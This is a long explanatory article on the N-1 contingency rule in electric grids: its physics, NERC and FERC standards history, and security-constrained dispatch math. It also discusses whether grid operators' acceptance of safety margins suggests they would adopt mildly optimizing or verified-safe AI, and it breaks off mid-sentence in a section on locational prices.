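# The N-1 rule in power grids: paying for safety margins, and whether grid operators would adopt cautious or verified AI

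## The N-1 rule and the question it raises about AI

The N-1 rule requires an electric power grid to stay within its limits after the sudden loss of any one element, such as a transmission line, a transformer or a generator. The name means that a grid with N elements in service must be able to keep running with N minus one. Operators in North America, Britain and continental Europe all work under some version of the rule. It costs money because a grid that can survive a failure at any moment often cannot make full use of its cheapest power plants.

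Some AI safety researchers propose systems that would give up a little performance to lower the risk of serious harm. Such systems need users who will accept that tradeoff. Grid operators look like good candidates because, under the N-1 rule, they have made the same general kind of tradeoff for decades. Whether the two tradeoffs are alike depends on exactly what operators give up, which depends on how a grid works.

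### Why one failure can become many

Electricity is still expensive to store in large quantities, though batteries are spreading, so generators have to produce most of it at the instant customers use it. FERC's *Reliability Primer* (2024), a staff guide from the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, likens each of North America's four large grids to a single machine. Throughout each grid, the current alternates at 60 cycles per second. This frequency rises when generators produce more than customers use and falls when they produce less. Small variations are normal, but large ones can damage turbines, and if the frequency falls far enough, automatic equipment cuts off blocks of customers to keep power on for the rest.

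When a large generator in Kentucky fails, the grid's frequency can dip everywhere from Miami to Toronto. Inertia, the energy stored in spinning machines, slows the fall. Governors, the speed controls on turbines, then raise the output of other plants within a fraction of a second, before anyone in a control room could act.

Besides keeping supply and demand in balance, a grid operator has to get the power to customers. Electricity spreads over every available path between generators and customers, with more of it on the paths that resist it less, so an operator cannot steer it down a chosen line the way a gas company opens a valve. When a line goes out of service, the power it was carrying shifts immediately to the remaining lines, in proportions determined by physics.

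Those lines also have limits. Current heats a line, making it stretch and sag, sometimes into a tree. Engineers therefore give each line a rating for continuous use and a higher emergency rating, which may hold for only two or four hours. If a line touches a tree or carries far too much current, a protective relay trips it, meaning that the relay opens a circuit breaker to disconnect the line. This protects the line but shifts its load onto neighbouring lines. If those lines were already close to their limits, they may trip too, in a chain of failures called a cascade. On August 14, 2003, a line in northern Ohio sagged into overgrown trees and tripped, three more lines did the same, and the failures spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada were affected.

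### The rule in a grid of two lines

A contingency is the sudden loss of a piece of grid equipment. Planned maintenance does not count, since operators can prepare for it. The N-1 rule covers each single contingency that matters. Because nobody knows which will come next, operators have to arrange the grid beforehand so that it can withstand any one of them. FERC calls this running the system in a "preventive mode".

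Suppose two identical parallel lines connect a region of cheap power plants to a city whose own plants cost twice as much to run. Each line can carry 100 megawatts (MW), and the city needs 200 MW. With both lines in service, the cheap plants could supply all of it without overloading either line. But if one line tripped, the full 200 MW would shift to the other, which would soon trip too because it can carry only half that. The N-1 rule therefore limits the two lines to 100 MW in total, 50 MW on each, so that either could carry the whole flow alone. The city's own plants have to produce the other 100 MW.

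The line limits and the two-to-one cost ratio come from *Understanding the Inefficiency of Security-Constrained Economic Dispatch* (Hajiesmaili, Cai and Mallada, 2017). With these figures, the N-1 rule raises the cost of generation by half. The city pays more for the same amount of electricity, but its supply continues if a line fails, which on most days doesn't happen. The rule is less restrictive in real networks, because the limit that applies after an outage is generally the higher emergency rating, and the power from a lost line usually has more than one other path to take.

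The operator could also run both lines at full capacity and rely on quick action after a failure, for example by having the city's plants raise their output within minutes. Engineers call this corrective security, as opposed to preventive security, which needs no action after the outage. Hajiesmaili and colleagues describe the preventive approach as simpler to carry out but more expensive and overly conservative. They found that most operators' dispatch programs still used it, and they suggest the reason may be partly historical, since corrective action needs more elaborate sensing, communication and control.

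After the grid survives one contingency, it has a different worst case. According to FERC, operators must generally bring the grid back within normal limits within 30 minutes, and into a condition where it could withstand the next-worst single loss. The plain N-1 rule therefore doesn't protect against two unrelated failures in the same few minutes. Operators do plan for some double losses, for instance where two lines hang from the same towers and one lightning strike could take out both, or where a dense city depends on the lines.

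### Who runs the grid and who writes the rule

In much of the United States the operator is an independent system operator (ISO), which runs a regional grid, and usually its wholesale market, without owning the lines. Some of these bodies are called regional transmission organizations, and "ISO" here covers them too. FERC regulates the markets of six ISOs, from California to New England. The state of Texas oversees the markets of a seventh, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT). ISOs own no power plants, as the American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, points out, but they decide which generators run, when, and at what output. Elsewhere in the country, traditional utilities do this work for their own areas under the same reliability rules.

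An ISO starts planning each day's supply the day before. Plant owners offer electricity at a price for each hour, and the ISO forecasts demand and accepts the cheapest set of offers that will meet it. In FERC's example, a 600 MW plant offers power at $50 per megawatt-hour, a 300 MW plant at $100, and a 150 MW plant at $150. If demand is 825 MW, the first two plants run and the third stays idle. Both running plants receive $100 per megawatt-hour, the price of the most expensive offer the ISO needed. This day-ahead market gives large plants time to start up and arrange fuel. It also gives the ISO time to prepare for congestion, which occurs when line limits keep cheap power from reaching customers who want it. In the two-line example, congestion forces the city's more expensive plants to run.

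Forecasts are never exactly right, so during the day the ISO runs a second, real-time market and adjusts the output of power plants every few minutes. It also buys reserves and other services to keep the grid stable. PJM's *What Happens in the Control Room* (2026) describes control-room work at PJM Interconnection, an ISO that serves more than 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C., over more than 88,000 miles of transmission lines. Its operators tell plants to raise or lower output, watch for lines nearing overload, and draw on hundreds of "what-if" scenarios that include equipment outages. They train for eight weeks a year. A second control room runs in parallel at all times in case the first one fails, which applies the reasoning behind the N-1 rule to the control room itself.

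The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit under government oversight, writes and enforces the reliability standards that ISOs must follow, including the N-1 rule. PJM (2021) explains that these standards have two aims. Adequacy means having enough supply to meet demand at all times, while operating reliability, also called security, means withstanding sudden disturbances. The N-1 rule concerns security, so a region with far more power plants than it needs could still break the rule on a mild afternoon by loading two lines too heavily.

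FERC is the federal agency above NERC. It cannot write a reliability standard, but it can approve one, send it back, or direct NERC to deal with a particular problem. Standards approved by FERC have been binding on the owners, operators and users of the grid since 2007; before that, compliance was voluntary. Six regional bodies carry out audits and investigations under NERC, and FERC can impose substantial fines. One of the six covers Texas, so the reliability standards apply to ERCOT even though FERC does not regulate its markets. FERC does regulate the market rules of the other ISOs and, according to its *What are Wholesale Electricity Markets?*, has the final say on changes to their protocols and operations. An ISO would therefore breach the standards if it ran with a thinner margin than they allow, and it would have to persuade its regulator before changing the way its market selects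 power plants.

Britain and the European Union have their own versions of the rule. Britain's is in the *National Electricity Transmission System Security and Quality of Supply Standard* (2026) from the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which sets criteria for planning and running the transmission system and includes cost-benefit techniques among its methods. NESO also uses a separate report on frequency risks, which compares the likelihood and impact of disturbances with the cost of securing the system against them. In the European Union, the rule is law under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017). Each transmission operator has to simulate every contingency on its list and assess whether the grid would stay within its security limits in the "(N-1) situation".

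### The argument from precedent, and a doubt

Mild optimization means deliberately limiting how hard a system pursues its objective, to reduce the harm from errors in that objective. *Mild optimization*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the AI safety discussion site GreaterWrong, gives the example of a very capable AI told to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops, because it is "not optimizing that hard", while a relentless one would keep looking for ways to raise its score. One design, the quantilizer, picks at random among the better actions in a trusted set.

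Verified-safe AI is AI whose outputs are shown to meet a stated safety specification in a stated model of the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) divides the idea into a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which produces a quantitative assurance that the system satisfies the specification. The assurance is relative to the world model, so the verifier cannot rule out dangers that the model leaves out.

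Grid operators know how to run their grids more cheaply, but under the N-1 rule they choose the more expensive way, hour after hour, to guard against failures that don't happen on most days. ISOs are also non-profits, so no shareholders would gain from a thinner margin. The argument is that such institutions should therefore be readier than most to adopt an AI system that gives up some performance for safety, either because it optimizes only mildly or because someone has to verify its decisions before they take effect.

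The doubt is about where in the process the operator accepts a higher cost for safety. Choosing how much each generator produces is called dispatch, and the computer program that does it minimizes cost. The U.S. Department of Energy describes the practice as using the least costly generator first, subject to transmission constraints and reliability requirements. The N-1 rule adds constraints to this calculation but does not change its objective. In the two-line example, the program sends exactly 100 MW to the city, rather than 90 MW for extra safety. If engineers raised each line's rating to 110 MW, the program would send 110 MW the next time it ran. The operator accepts a higher cost by following the rule, but the program still minimizes cost as far as the limits allow.

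The N-1 rule protects against equipment failure, while mild optimization is meant to protect against a faulty objective. A program that minimizes cost within N-1 limits lacks that second protection. If a typing error enters a plant's offer at a tenth of the true price, the program will take as much power from that plant as the limits permit. The lines will be safe, but the dispatch will be wrong. Operators' long history of respecting limits therefore does not show that they would welcome a program that deliberately stops short of the best answer it can find.

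Verified-safe AI does better in this comparison because grid operators already check proposed operating conditions against a network model, a list of contingencies and a set of limits. They could check an AI system's output in much the same way, but that doesn't mean they would want such a system. Mandatory standards require operators to follow the N-1 rule, and FERC gives the purpose of ISOs as delivering electricity both reliably and "at the lowest cost possible". Operators' record may show a preference for safety that would carry over to new tools, or it may show only that they meet the limits in force and economize on everything else.

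## What the NERC standards require and how they became binding

### From peer pressure to law

In North America, the N-1 rule began as something utilities expected of one another. According to *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model*, by the FERC lawyers First and Faugust (2025), utilities formed a committee in 1962 to write voluntary operating guides for their increasingly interconnected grids. After a blackout across the Northeast in 1965, the Federal Power Commission, FERC's predecessor, recommended a more formal body. The industry founded it in 1968 as the National Electric Reliability Council, the predecessor of today's NERC. The council could not punish anyone, so it relied on peer pressure and on each utility's interest in having neighbouring utilities operate carefully.

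Competition strained that arrangement. In the 1990s regulators opened the transmission grid to rival sellers of power, and a company that paid for wide margins could now lose business to one that didn't. In 1997 the council's expert panel recommended mandatory standards under federal oversight, and a task force advising the Department of Energy came to the same view. NERC then led the drafting of a bill. Its supporters included the trade associations of public and private utilities, rural cooperatives, independent power producers and large industrial customers, as well as the energy trader Enron. Members of Congress put the text into several bills over the next few years, but none became law.

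The blackout of August 2003 ended the deadlock. Investigators found that companies' violations of NERC's voluntary standards had contributed directly to the failure. In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress adopted NERC's text almost word for word. The Act lets FERC certify a single organization to write and enforce standards, and FERC chose NERC in 2006. In Order 693, issued in March 2007, FERC approved 83 of the 107 standards NERC had submitted and directed NERC to modify 56 of those 83. The 83 standards became enforceable that June. Under the Act, no standard may require a company to build new lines or power plants, but a standard can require a level of performance that a company finds it can reach only by building.

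Operators' long record under the N-1 rule is therefore weaker evidence of voluntary caution than it first appears. Some companies fell short while compliance was optional, and Congress acted only after the 2003 blackout. Most ISOs formed in the late 1990s and took over a practice utilities had already established. Still, the industry's own organizations had asked for binding standards six years before the blackout, and utilities, ISOs and other interested parties still vote on each draft before NERC sends it to FERC. They wanted a rule that would also bind their neighbours and competitors. An operator that would hesitate to pay for cautious AI alone might, for the same reason, support a requirement that applied to everyone.

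### Planning for failures years ahead

NERC has separate standards for planning the grid and for running it. The planning standard, *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements* (TPL-001-5.1), took effect on July 1, 2023. It applies to transmission planners and planning coordinators, a role ISOs commonly fill. Each year they must assess their part of the grid at peak demand one or two years ahead and again five years ahead, at a quieter time in one of those years, and at peak in some later year. For the first five years they must also change an assumption, such as the demand forecast or the retirement date of a power plant, by enough to stress the modelled grid. Then they remove pieces of equipment from the model and calculate what happens.

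After each simulated failure, the grid must remain stable, with equipment within its ratings, voltages within acceptable limits and no cascading failures. The planner may assume that operators will respond, such as by changing power plant output, if they could finish within the time that the equipment's short-term ratings allow. The planning standard therefore allows some corrective security, even though most dispatch programs are preventive.

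The standard also limits who may lose power. Customers whom the failed equipment served directly will go dark whatever anyone does, and the standard accepts this. Engineers call it non-consequential load loss when any other customers lose supply, including those whom an operator cuts off deliberately to protect the rest of the grid. Whether a planner may count on it depends on what has failed:

| Category | What fails | May the plan cut off other customers? |
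|---|---|---|
| P0 | Nothing | No |
| P1 | One generator, line, transformer, voltage-support device or pole of a direct-current line | No, with a narrow exception |
| P2 | One line section opens without a short circuit | No, with a narrow exception |
| P2 | A short circuit on a busbar (the conductor where lines meet in a substation) or inside a circuit breaker | No above 300 kilovolts (kV); yes at lower voltages, or if the breaker ties two busbars together |
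| P3 | One generator and then, after operators have adjusted the system, one more element | No, with a narrow exception |
| P4 | A short circuit, plus a breaker that sticks instead of opening | No above 300 kV; yes at lower voltages, or if the breaker ties two busbars together |
| P5 | A short circuit, plus the failure of a protection component that has no backup | No above 300 kV; yes at lower voltages |
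| P6 | One line, transformer, voltage-support device or direct-current pole and then, after adjustments, another | Yes |
| P7 | Two lines on the same towers, or both poles of a direct-current line | Yes |

Companies that have bought firm transmission service, the highest-priority right to move power across the grid, get largely the same protection. The main difference is that a planner may curtail their transfers by shifting output among power plants obligated to adjust, as long as no other customers lose supply.

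The plain N-1 rule corresponds to P1 and the opened line in P2. Category P3 goes further and requires a region that has already lost a power plant to be able to lose another element without cutting anyone else off. After two successive line failures, the plan may cut customers off but must still prevent a cascade. P3 is probably stricter because generators are out of service much more often than lines.

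Beyond P7, the standard lists extreme events, such as the loss of a major gas pipeline, a wildfire, a successful cyberattack or the failure of every line in one corridor. Planners must study the ones they expect to have the worst effects. If a simulation shows a cascade, they must evaluate ways to make it less likely or less harmful, but they do not have to adopt any. The standard sorts failures by type and voltage, and does not require planners to estimate the probability of a particular blackout, multiply it by the damage, and compare the result with the cost of prevention.

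When a simulated grid fails the test for P0 to P7, the planner has to write a corrective action plan. The plan can include new equipment, automatic schemes that trip generators, changes in operating procedure, or payments to customers who reduce demand. The planner doesn't have to act on a failure that appears in only one of the stressed cases. If events outside the planner's control delay the remedy, the planner may rely on cutting off customers in the meantime, as long as it documents the problem and is working to fix it. FERC gave the example of a state road-widening project that took land meant for a substation.

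TPL-001-5.1, the latest version of NERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements*, made its largest change to protection systems. If the equipment that should isolate a short circuit fails, more distant breakers have to do it instead, so the fault lasts longer and takes out more of the grid. An earlier version, TPL-001-4, counted only a failed relay under P5. The latest version adds other single points of failure, including a lone communications link, the substation's direct-current supply, and the control circuit that opens the breaker. It exempts some of these where a control centre monitors them and would notice a failure. Planners had until mid-2025 to prepare corrective action plans for the weaknesses that the wider definition exposed, but the repairs could follow later.

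NERC is working on a successor, TPL-001-6. New York State Reliability Council's *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary* (2026) listed a vote on a draft for April 24 to May 4, 2026. The draft responds to a 2023 FERC order about solar plants, wind farms and batteries, which connect to the grid through electronic inverters rather than spinning machines. A separate standard, TPL-008-1, covers extreme heat and cold because NERC found a gap in how the existing planning standards addressed them. FERC (2025) approved it that February.

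### Limits and deadlines in the control room

When running the grid in real time, operators follow other NERC standards, chiefly TOP-001 on transmission operations and BAL-002 on reserves. TOP-001 relies on system operating limits, which are the equipment ratings, voltage limits and stability limits that operators use to judge both the grid's present condition and the condition it would be in after a contingency. An operator can therefore exceed a limit while all equipment is working normally. In the example of two 100 MW lines, sending 120 MW to the city puts only 60 MW on each line, but it already exceeds a limit because losing one line would leave 120 MW on the other.

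NERC calls a limit an interconnection reliability operating limit if exceeding it could make the grid unstable, split it apart or start a cascade. Each of these limits has a maximum time for which an operator may exceed it, never longer than 30 minutes. Ordinary limits have no single deadline. The operator has to start its plan for ending the exceedance, and the time available depends on the plan and on how long the equipment can bear the load.

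Transmission operators must ensure that someone performs a real-time assessment at least once every 30 minutes, to find exceedances that have not yet caused visible trouble. The assessment uses current measurements to calculate the grid's present state and its state after potential contingencies. Many control rooms run one every few minutes. The requirement still applies if the software fails, so operators keep backups, such as having a neighbouring control centre run the assessment.

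BAL-002 applies the N-1 idea to supply. A balancing authority, often an ISO, matches supply to demand within an area. It must work out the most supply that a single failure could remove and prepare to have at least that much contingency reserve. If the largest possible loss is a nuclear reactor producing 1,200 MW, the reserve must be at least 1,200 MW. After a large loss, the authority has 15 minutes to restore the balance between supply and demand, then another 90 minutes to rebuild the reserve. For up to 105 minutes, the area may therefore have too little reserve to replace another loss of the same size.

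These rules set thresholds and deadlines, so an operator running a line at 99% of its limit complies as fully as one running it at 70%.

Canadian provinces adopt reliability standards under their own laws, and Alberta gives its ISO a larger role in the process than US law does. The Alberta Utilities Commission (AUC) must follow the ISO's recommendation to approve or reject a standard unless an interested person shows that the recommendation is technically deficient or against the public interest. AUC's *Proposed updates to Alberta's transmission planning and system operating limit reliability standards* (2026) concerned provincial versions of NERC's TPL-001-5.1 and TOP-001-6, so the ISO was still working from NERC's rules rather than a looser set of its own.

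### Audits and penalties

NERC's regional bodies carry out audits, investigations and spot checks, and review the reports that companies file on themselves. First and Faugust put the number of registered companies and agencies at 1,200 to 1,400 for most of the period since 2007. It recently passed 1,800, as FERC pressed for more wind and solar plants to be registered. Auditors look for evidence, which planners must keep for three years. NERC also grades violations in advance. Skipping the studies for one of the categories P2 to P7 is a moderate violation, and skipping those for P1 is a severe one.

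The maximum penalty rises with inflation. eCFR's *Civil Monetary Penalty Inflation Adjustment*, the online text of the federal regulation, listed it as $1,584,648 per violation per day in August 2026. At that rate, a 30-day violation could cost more than $47 million. After a blackout on February 26, 2008, Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million to resolve possible violations of the standards. According to First and Faugust, an engineer had disabled a second level of protection without telling the dispatcher on duty, and nobody in the control room knew. Because the fault lay in communication, the case is little evidence of whether operators are tempted to run lines too hard to save money.

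An operator that let an AI system choose its dispatch would still need records to show the same auditors that the grid had stayed within its limits or returned to them in time.

### How much weight cost may carry

In 2006, FERC explained in Order 672 how it would judge proposed standards, in a passage NERC reprints in *FERC's Criteria for Approving Reliability Standards (from Order 672)*. A standard does not have to impose the best available practice regardless of cost, and its drafters may consider the size of the companies that must comply and what compliance would cost them. But NERC may not propose a "lowest common denominator", a rule as weak as the least effective practice in use, merely to spare companies reasonable expenses. Small companies must also pay for compliance.

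FERC also said that a standard should not unreasonably restrict the use of transmission capacity beyond what reliability needs, and it gives special attention to any effect on competition. If NERC balances reliability against environmental or social goals, it has to explain how. These criteria include no formula for weighing the cost of a margin against the damage it prevents.

Another criterion is that each standard should come with an objective measure of compliance, so that auditors can enforce it consistently. A rule that an AI system's dispatch must pass a specified N-1 check would meet this criterion easily. It would be more difficult to write a rule against optimizing too hard, because someone would first have to define "too hard" as a quantity that auditors could measure. A quantilizer has such a quantity, the fraction q of a trusted set from which it chooses, but regulators would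 also need to agree on the trusted set.

### The dispute over cutting off customers after one failure

The narrow exception in the table above came out of a six-year argument about cost. Suppose two lines supply a small town, and on the hottest evenings losing one would overload the other. The utility could build a third line. It could instead plan to cut power to part of the town if a line failed on such an evening, which would be much cheaper and would not endanger the wider grid.

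The standard that FERC approved in 2007 had an ambiguous footnote that seemed to allow the cheaper choice in some places. Two utilities, Entergy and Northern Indiana, argued for keeping it. They said that without it, companies would have to make expensive upgrades, and customers would pay higher rates, just to avoid local outages. FERC replied that these were arguments about "economics, not reliability", and told NERC to clarify the footnote. Nearly three years later NERC had not done so, and FERC's *Order Setting Deadline for Compliance* (2010) gave it until the end of June. FERC then extended the deadline to March 2011 and conceded that an exception might be acceptable at the fringes of the grid if a planner could justify it technically.

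NERC's proposal allowed planners to rely on cutting off customers after a single contingency if they documented the alternatives and discussed the plan with those affected in an open process. NERC argued that this was essentially an economic decision about quality of service. State regulators added that they, not FERC, should decide how much local interruption was acceptable.

FERC's Order 762, *Transmission Planning Reliability Standards* (2012), sent the proposal back. The commission objected that a planner could cut off as many customers as necessary to keep the rest supplied, provided it held a meeting first. It was impressed by a comment from California's State Water Project, which runs very large pumps. The project had discovered that its transmission planner, without consulting it, was relying on interrupting the pumps instead of upgrading the grid, although the project was supposedly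 receiving the same firm service as other customers.

NERC thought any fixed limit on the megawatts planners could cut off would be arbitrary. Three transmission planners and owners, the Bonneville Power Administration, ITC and Duke Energy, objected that planners would plan up to the limit instead of beginning, as they did then, from the premise that nobody should lose power after a single failure. FERC agreed that with a limit of 50 MW, planners might choose to cut off up to 50 MW as their first response to any problem. It also rejected a limit based on a percentage of peak demand, since even 1% of PJM's peak was about 1,600 MW, enough to supply a city.

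This exchange is unusually direct evidence of how the industry treats limits. Experienced planners and their regulator expected an allowance to become a target, even though it was meant to keep interruptions rare. A least-cost dispatch program similarly turns a line rating into a target.

FERC suggested combining a numerical limit with case-by-case review, and NERC proposed a rule that did so. FERC approved it in Order 786, published in the Federal Register as *Transmission Planning Reliability Standards* (2013). In the United States, a plan may now cut off at most 75 MW of other customers after a single contingency. For the small town, the utility would have to hold open meetings and disclose how many people would lose power, how often and for how long, how this would affect their health and safety, and what alternatives it had rejected. If the plan involved 25 MW or more, or a failure above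 300 kV, the utility would also have to confirm that retail service regulators did not object before relying on it in the coming year. NERC would then check for harm to the wider grid. FERC said such plans should be rare.

The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO) supported the new standard overall but asked FERC to remove or clarify the step involving state regulators, which it called an administrative burden with no matching benefit. FERC declined. MISO objected to the procedure, not the 75 MW cap, so its complaint isn't evidence that ISOs wanted thinner margins. It does suggest that an ISO may resist a safeguard it otherwise supports if each use requires approval from an outside body, as some schemes for verifying AI decisions would.

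## How outage limits and reserves enter the dispatch calculation

An ISO meets most of its operating limits by writing them as constraints into the optimization program that sets the output of its power plants. The program searches for the lowest-cost dispatch that satisfies a list of equations and inequalities, and the N-1 rule makes that list much longer.

### Least-cost dispatch on an intact grid

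Engineers model a grid as a set of buses, the points where generators and customers connect, with lines between them. Economic dispatch chooses the generator outputs that meet demand at least cost within the limits of the intact network. Hajiesmaili and colleagues write it for a grid with one generator and one block of demand at each bus. In slightly simplified notation, the problem is to minimize the total cost

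Σᵢ cᵢqᵢ

while satisfying three conditions:

- Generator limits: 0 ≤ qᵢ ≤ Qᵢ at every bus i
- Power balance: Σᵢ qᵢ = Σᵢ dᵢ
- Flow limits: −Fₗ ≤ Σᵢ Hₗᵢ(qᵢ − dᵢ) ≤ Fₗ on every line l

The symbol Σᵢ means a sum over all buses. At bus i, qᵢ is the generator's output in megawatts, cᵢ is its cost per megawatt-hour, Qᵢ is the most it can produce and dᵢ is demand. Line l can carry at most Fₗ, which appears twice because power can flow in either direction. The program solves for the outputs qᵢ, and everything else is an input.

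The shift factor Hₗᵢ is the share of a megawatt added at bus i and removed at a fixed reference bus that travels along line l. With a shift factor of 0.3, an extra 10 MW at bus i adds 3 MW to the flow on the line. If the shift factor is negative, more output at bus i reduces the flow.

According to Guler (2009), in *Multiarea System Reliability*, real alternating-current flows approximately follow such simple proportions when voltages stay close to their nominal values, the voltage waves at the two ends of a line are only slightly out of step, and losses are negligible. Guler accepts that factors based on these assumptions can introduce errors, but solving the full equations for every possible outage takes far more computing. The simplified model also ignores voltage problems, so ISOs have to express voltage and stability limits as caps on the flow through particular lines.

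### One more set of flow limits for each outage

Security-constrained economic dispatch (SCED) keeps the same cost formula and the same three conditions. For every outage k on the ISO's list, it adds a further condition:

−Fₗ⁽ᵏ⁾ ≤ Σᵢ Hₗᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾(qᵢ − dᵢ) ≤ Fₗ⁽ᵏ⁾ on every surviving line l

The superscript k marks values that apply after that outage. The shift factors change because power spreads differently over a network with one fewer line. The limits can change too, because operators can use emergency ratings for a short time.

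The outputs qᵢ have no superscript because a single dispatch has to satisfy the limits of the intact grid and the limits after every listed outage, without anyone adjusting a power plant after the outage. This makes the calculation preventive. *AT-SKM-Net* (2026), which presents a trainable method for satisfying strict linear limits, uses the same structure, with one dispatch shared by all the outage scenarios and a different electrical state of the network in each.

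SCED can't cost less than economic dispatch, because its extra conditions can only rule out dispatches. The price of security is the cost of SCED divided by the cost of economic dispatch, so it is at least 1.

To model a generator failure, the program also needs an assumption about which plants replace the lost output. *Managing Flexibility in Multi-Area Power Systems* (2014) divides the missing power among the remaining generators in proportion to their capacity. If a plant producing 300 MW fails, a generator with a fifth of the remaining capacity supplies an extra 60 MW. The program adds the resulting change in flow on each line to the line's existing flow and compares the total with the line's limit.

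### Predicting flows after an outage

Recomputing all the shift factors for each outage would mean inverting a large matrix every time. Engineers avoid this with line-outage factors. In the form that *Topology-based Approximations for N-1 Contingency Constraints in Power Transmission Networks* (2022) uses, the flow on line l after the loss of line k is

fₗ + Lₗₖfₖ

where fₗ and fₖ are the flows before the outage and Lₗₖ is the fraction of line k's flow that moves to line l.

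Guler derives this fraction by simulating the outage of line k with the line still in the model. An imaginary transfer injects t megawatts at one end of the line and withdraws t at the other. Part of the transfer flows along line k and the rest goes around through other lines. Guler chooses t so that the total flow on line k is exactly t. All the power on line k then comes from the imaginary injection and leaves through the imaginary withdrawal, so the line exchanges nothing with the rest of the grid, which behaves as though the line were gone.

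Let φₖ be the share of the transfer that flows on line k and φₗ the share that flows on line l. The required size of the transfer is t = fₖ/(1 − φₖ), and it adds φₗt to line l. So

Lₗₖ = φₗ/(1 − φₖ)

With two identical parallel lines, each carries half of any transfer, and the factor is 0.5/0.5 = 1, so the remaining line takes on all of the lost line's flow. With three identical lines, the factor is (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2, so if each carries 60 MW, losing one leaves 90 MW on each of the others. If line k is the only connection between its two ends, φₖ is 1 and the formula divides by zero. Guler shows that this corresponds physically to the grid splitting in two when the line is lost. Guler also extends the method to several simultaneous outages, for studying cascades, which requires solving one equation per lost line.

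The factors depend only on the network, so an ISO can calculate them in advance. *Fast and Certified Bounding of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation* (2025) similarly computes a few constants once for each outage and stores them, instead of inverting a new matrix.

### Keeping the problem small

A grid with m lines has 2m(m − 1) post-outage flow limits at any single moment. That is four limits for two lines and nearly 200 million for 10,000 lines.

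The day-ahead problem is larger still because it covers many hours and also decides which plants to switch on, which is called unit commitment. Xavier, Qiu and Ahmed (2019), in *Learning to Solve Large-Scale Security-Constrained Unit Commitment Problems*, point out that so many limits can exhaust a computer's memory, and that MISO had only three or four hours to produce a schedule and had to solve the problem several times in that period. The problem is manageable because a dispatch that satisfies a small, well-chosen subset of the limits automatically satisfies the rest.

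The method they started from finds that subset by trial:

1. Solve the problem with no flow limits at all.
2. Calculate the flow on every line in every hour, with the grid intact and after each outage, and list the overloads.
3. For each line and hour, keep only the worst overload. Then, for each hour, keep only the 15 worst.
4. Add the limits that correspond to those overloads and solve again.
5. Repeat until there are no overloads.

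MISO built and tested its own version, which outperformed the methods it had been using. The check in step 2 always covers every line and every listed outage, so the shortcut saves time without weakening the N-1 rule.

Xavier and colleagues then used machine learning to guess the right subset of limits. Their predictor finds past cases similar to the coming day and starts with any limit that mattered in at least a tenth of them. If it misses one, the check finds the overload and the program runs again. Together with a second predictor that suggests a starting schedule, this made the calculation 4.3 times faster on average across nine realistic European test grids. A more aggressive version, which also guessed which plants would be on or off, was 10.2 times faster. It gave up the guarantee of finding the cheapest schedule, although the researchers saw no loss of quality in their tests. In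 both versions, the check catches overloaded lines even when the predictions are wrong, so an ISO can accept this kind of AI without trusting it.

In 2019, according to the same paper, operators still relied on experience and outside studies to choose which limits to include. In Texas, operators are still involved under ERCOT's *Power Operations Bulletin # 2038* (2026), a control-room procedure in force since September 1. A separate program calculates how each outage would affect the present grid. When the predicted flow on a line approaches 98% of its emergency rating, an operator checks that the model describes the outage correctly and that measured flows match the calculated ones. The operator then activates the limit in SCED if at least one generating unit has a shift factor of 2% or more on the line. If no unit does, changing plant output would barely help, so the operator leaves the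 limit out and asks engineers for a plan to use if the outage happens.

### The two-line city in full

The earlier example of a city with two 100 MW lines is the simplest case of SCED. The cheap generator is at bus 1 and costs 1 per megawatt-hour. The city is at bus 2, with 200 MW of demand and a generator that costs 2 per megawatt-hour.

Without the N-1 rule, the cost is 200 an hour. With it, the line-outage factor of 1 limits the total flow to 100 MW, which raises the cost to 100 × 1 + 100 × 2 = 300 an hour. The price of security is the ratio of the two costs, 300/200 = 1.5.

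Hajiesmaili and colleagues give the general formula for two buses. Let T₀ be the most that can flow between them with both lines in service, and T₁ the most that can flow under the N-1 rule. For lines with limits F₁ and F₂,

T₁ = min(F₁, F₂)

T₀ = (b₁ + b₂) × min(F₁/b₁, F₂/b₂)

where b₁ and b₂ measure how readily each line carries power. In the example T₁ is 100 and T₀ is 200. If the cheap generator is large enough to supply all demand, the price of security is

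[c₁(d₁ + min(T₁, d₂)) + c₂ max(d₂ − T₁, 0)] / [c₁(d₁ + min(T₀, d₂)) + c₂ max(d₂ − T₀, 0)]

The top line is the cost of SCED and the bottom line is the cost of economic dispatch. In both, cheap power serves local demand d₁ and as much of the city's demand d₂ as the lines allow, and the city's generator supplies the rest.

This ratio is greatest when all the demand is in the city and exactly fills both lines. It then equals

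c₂/c₁ − (c₂ − c₁)T₁/(c₁T₀)

With these numbers, the formula gives 2 − 100/200 = 1.5, so the example is the worst case for these lines and costs. For any two identical lines, the formula simplifies to (1 + c₂/c₁)/2. If city power cost four times as much as distant power, the price of security could reach 2.5.

At other levels of demand, the same lines and generators give lower ratios:

| City demand (MW) | Hourly cost without the rule | Hourly cost with the rule | Price of security |
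|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 80 | 1.00 |
| 150 | 150 | 200 | 1.33 |
| 200 | 200 | 300 | 1.50 |
| 300 | 400 | 500 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 1,800 | 1,900 | 1.06 |

Below 100 MW the rule costs nothing, because one line could carry all the flow. Above 200 MW it costs a constant 100 an hour, and the price of security, a ratio, falls only because the total bill grows. The ratio can therefore mislead anyone who reads it as an amount of money. Hajiesmaili and colleagues found that, with 400 MW of total demand, moving half of it from the city to the cheap bus raises the ratio from 1.17 to 1.25, although the extra cost is still 100 an hour.

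The price of security also depends on the supply of cheap power. If the distant generator could produce only 100 MW, the city would need 100 MW of its own power with or without the rule, and the price of security would be 1. Expanding the distant generator to 200 MW raises it to 1.5, even with the same rule and lines, because there is now cheap power that the rule keeps out.

### How the limits set local prices

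When a limit restricts the dispatch, its shadow price is the amount by which the total cost would fall if the limit were one megawatt higher. In the two-line example, raising the N-1 limit from 100 to 101 MW would replace one megawatt of city power with distant power and save 1 an hour, so the shadow price is 1. A limit that doesn't restrict the dispatch has a shadow price of zero.

SCED uses these shadow prices to calculate a separate price at each bus. The formula in ERCOT's *Methodology for Setting Maximum Shadow Prices for Network and Power Balance Constraints* (2025) is

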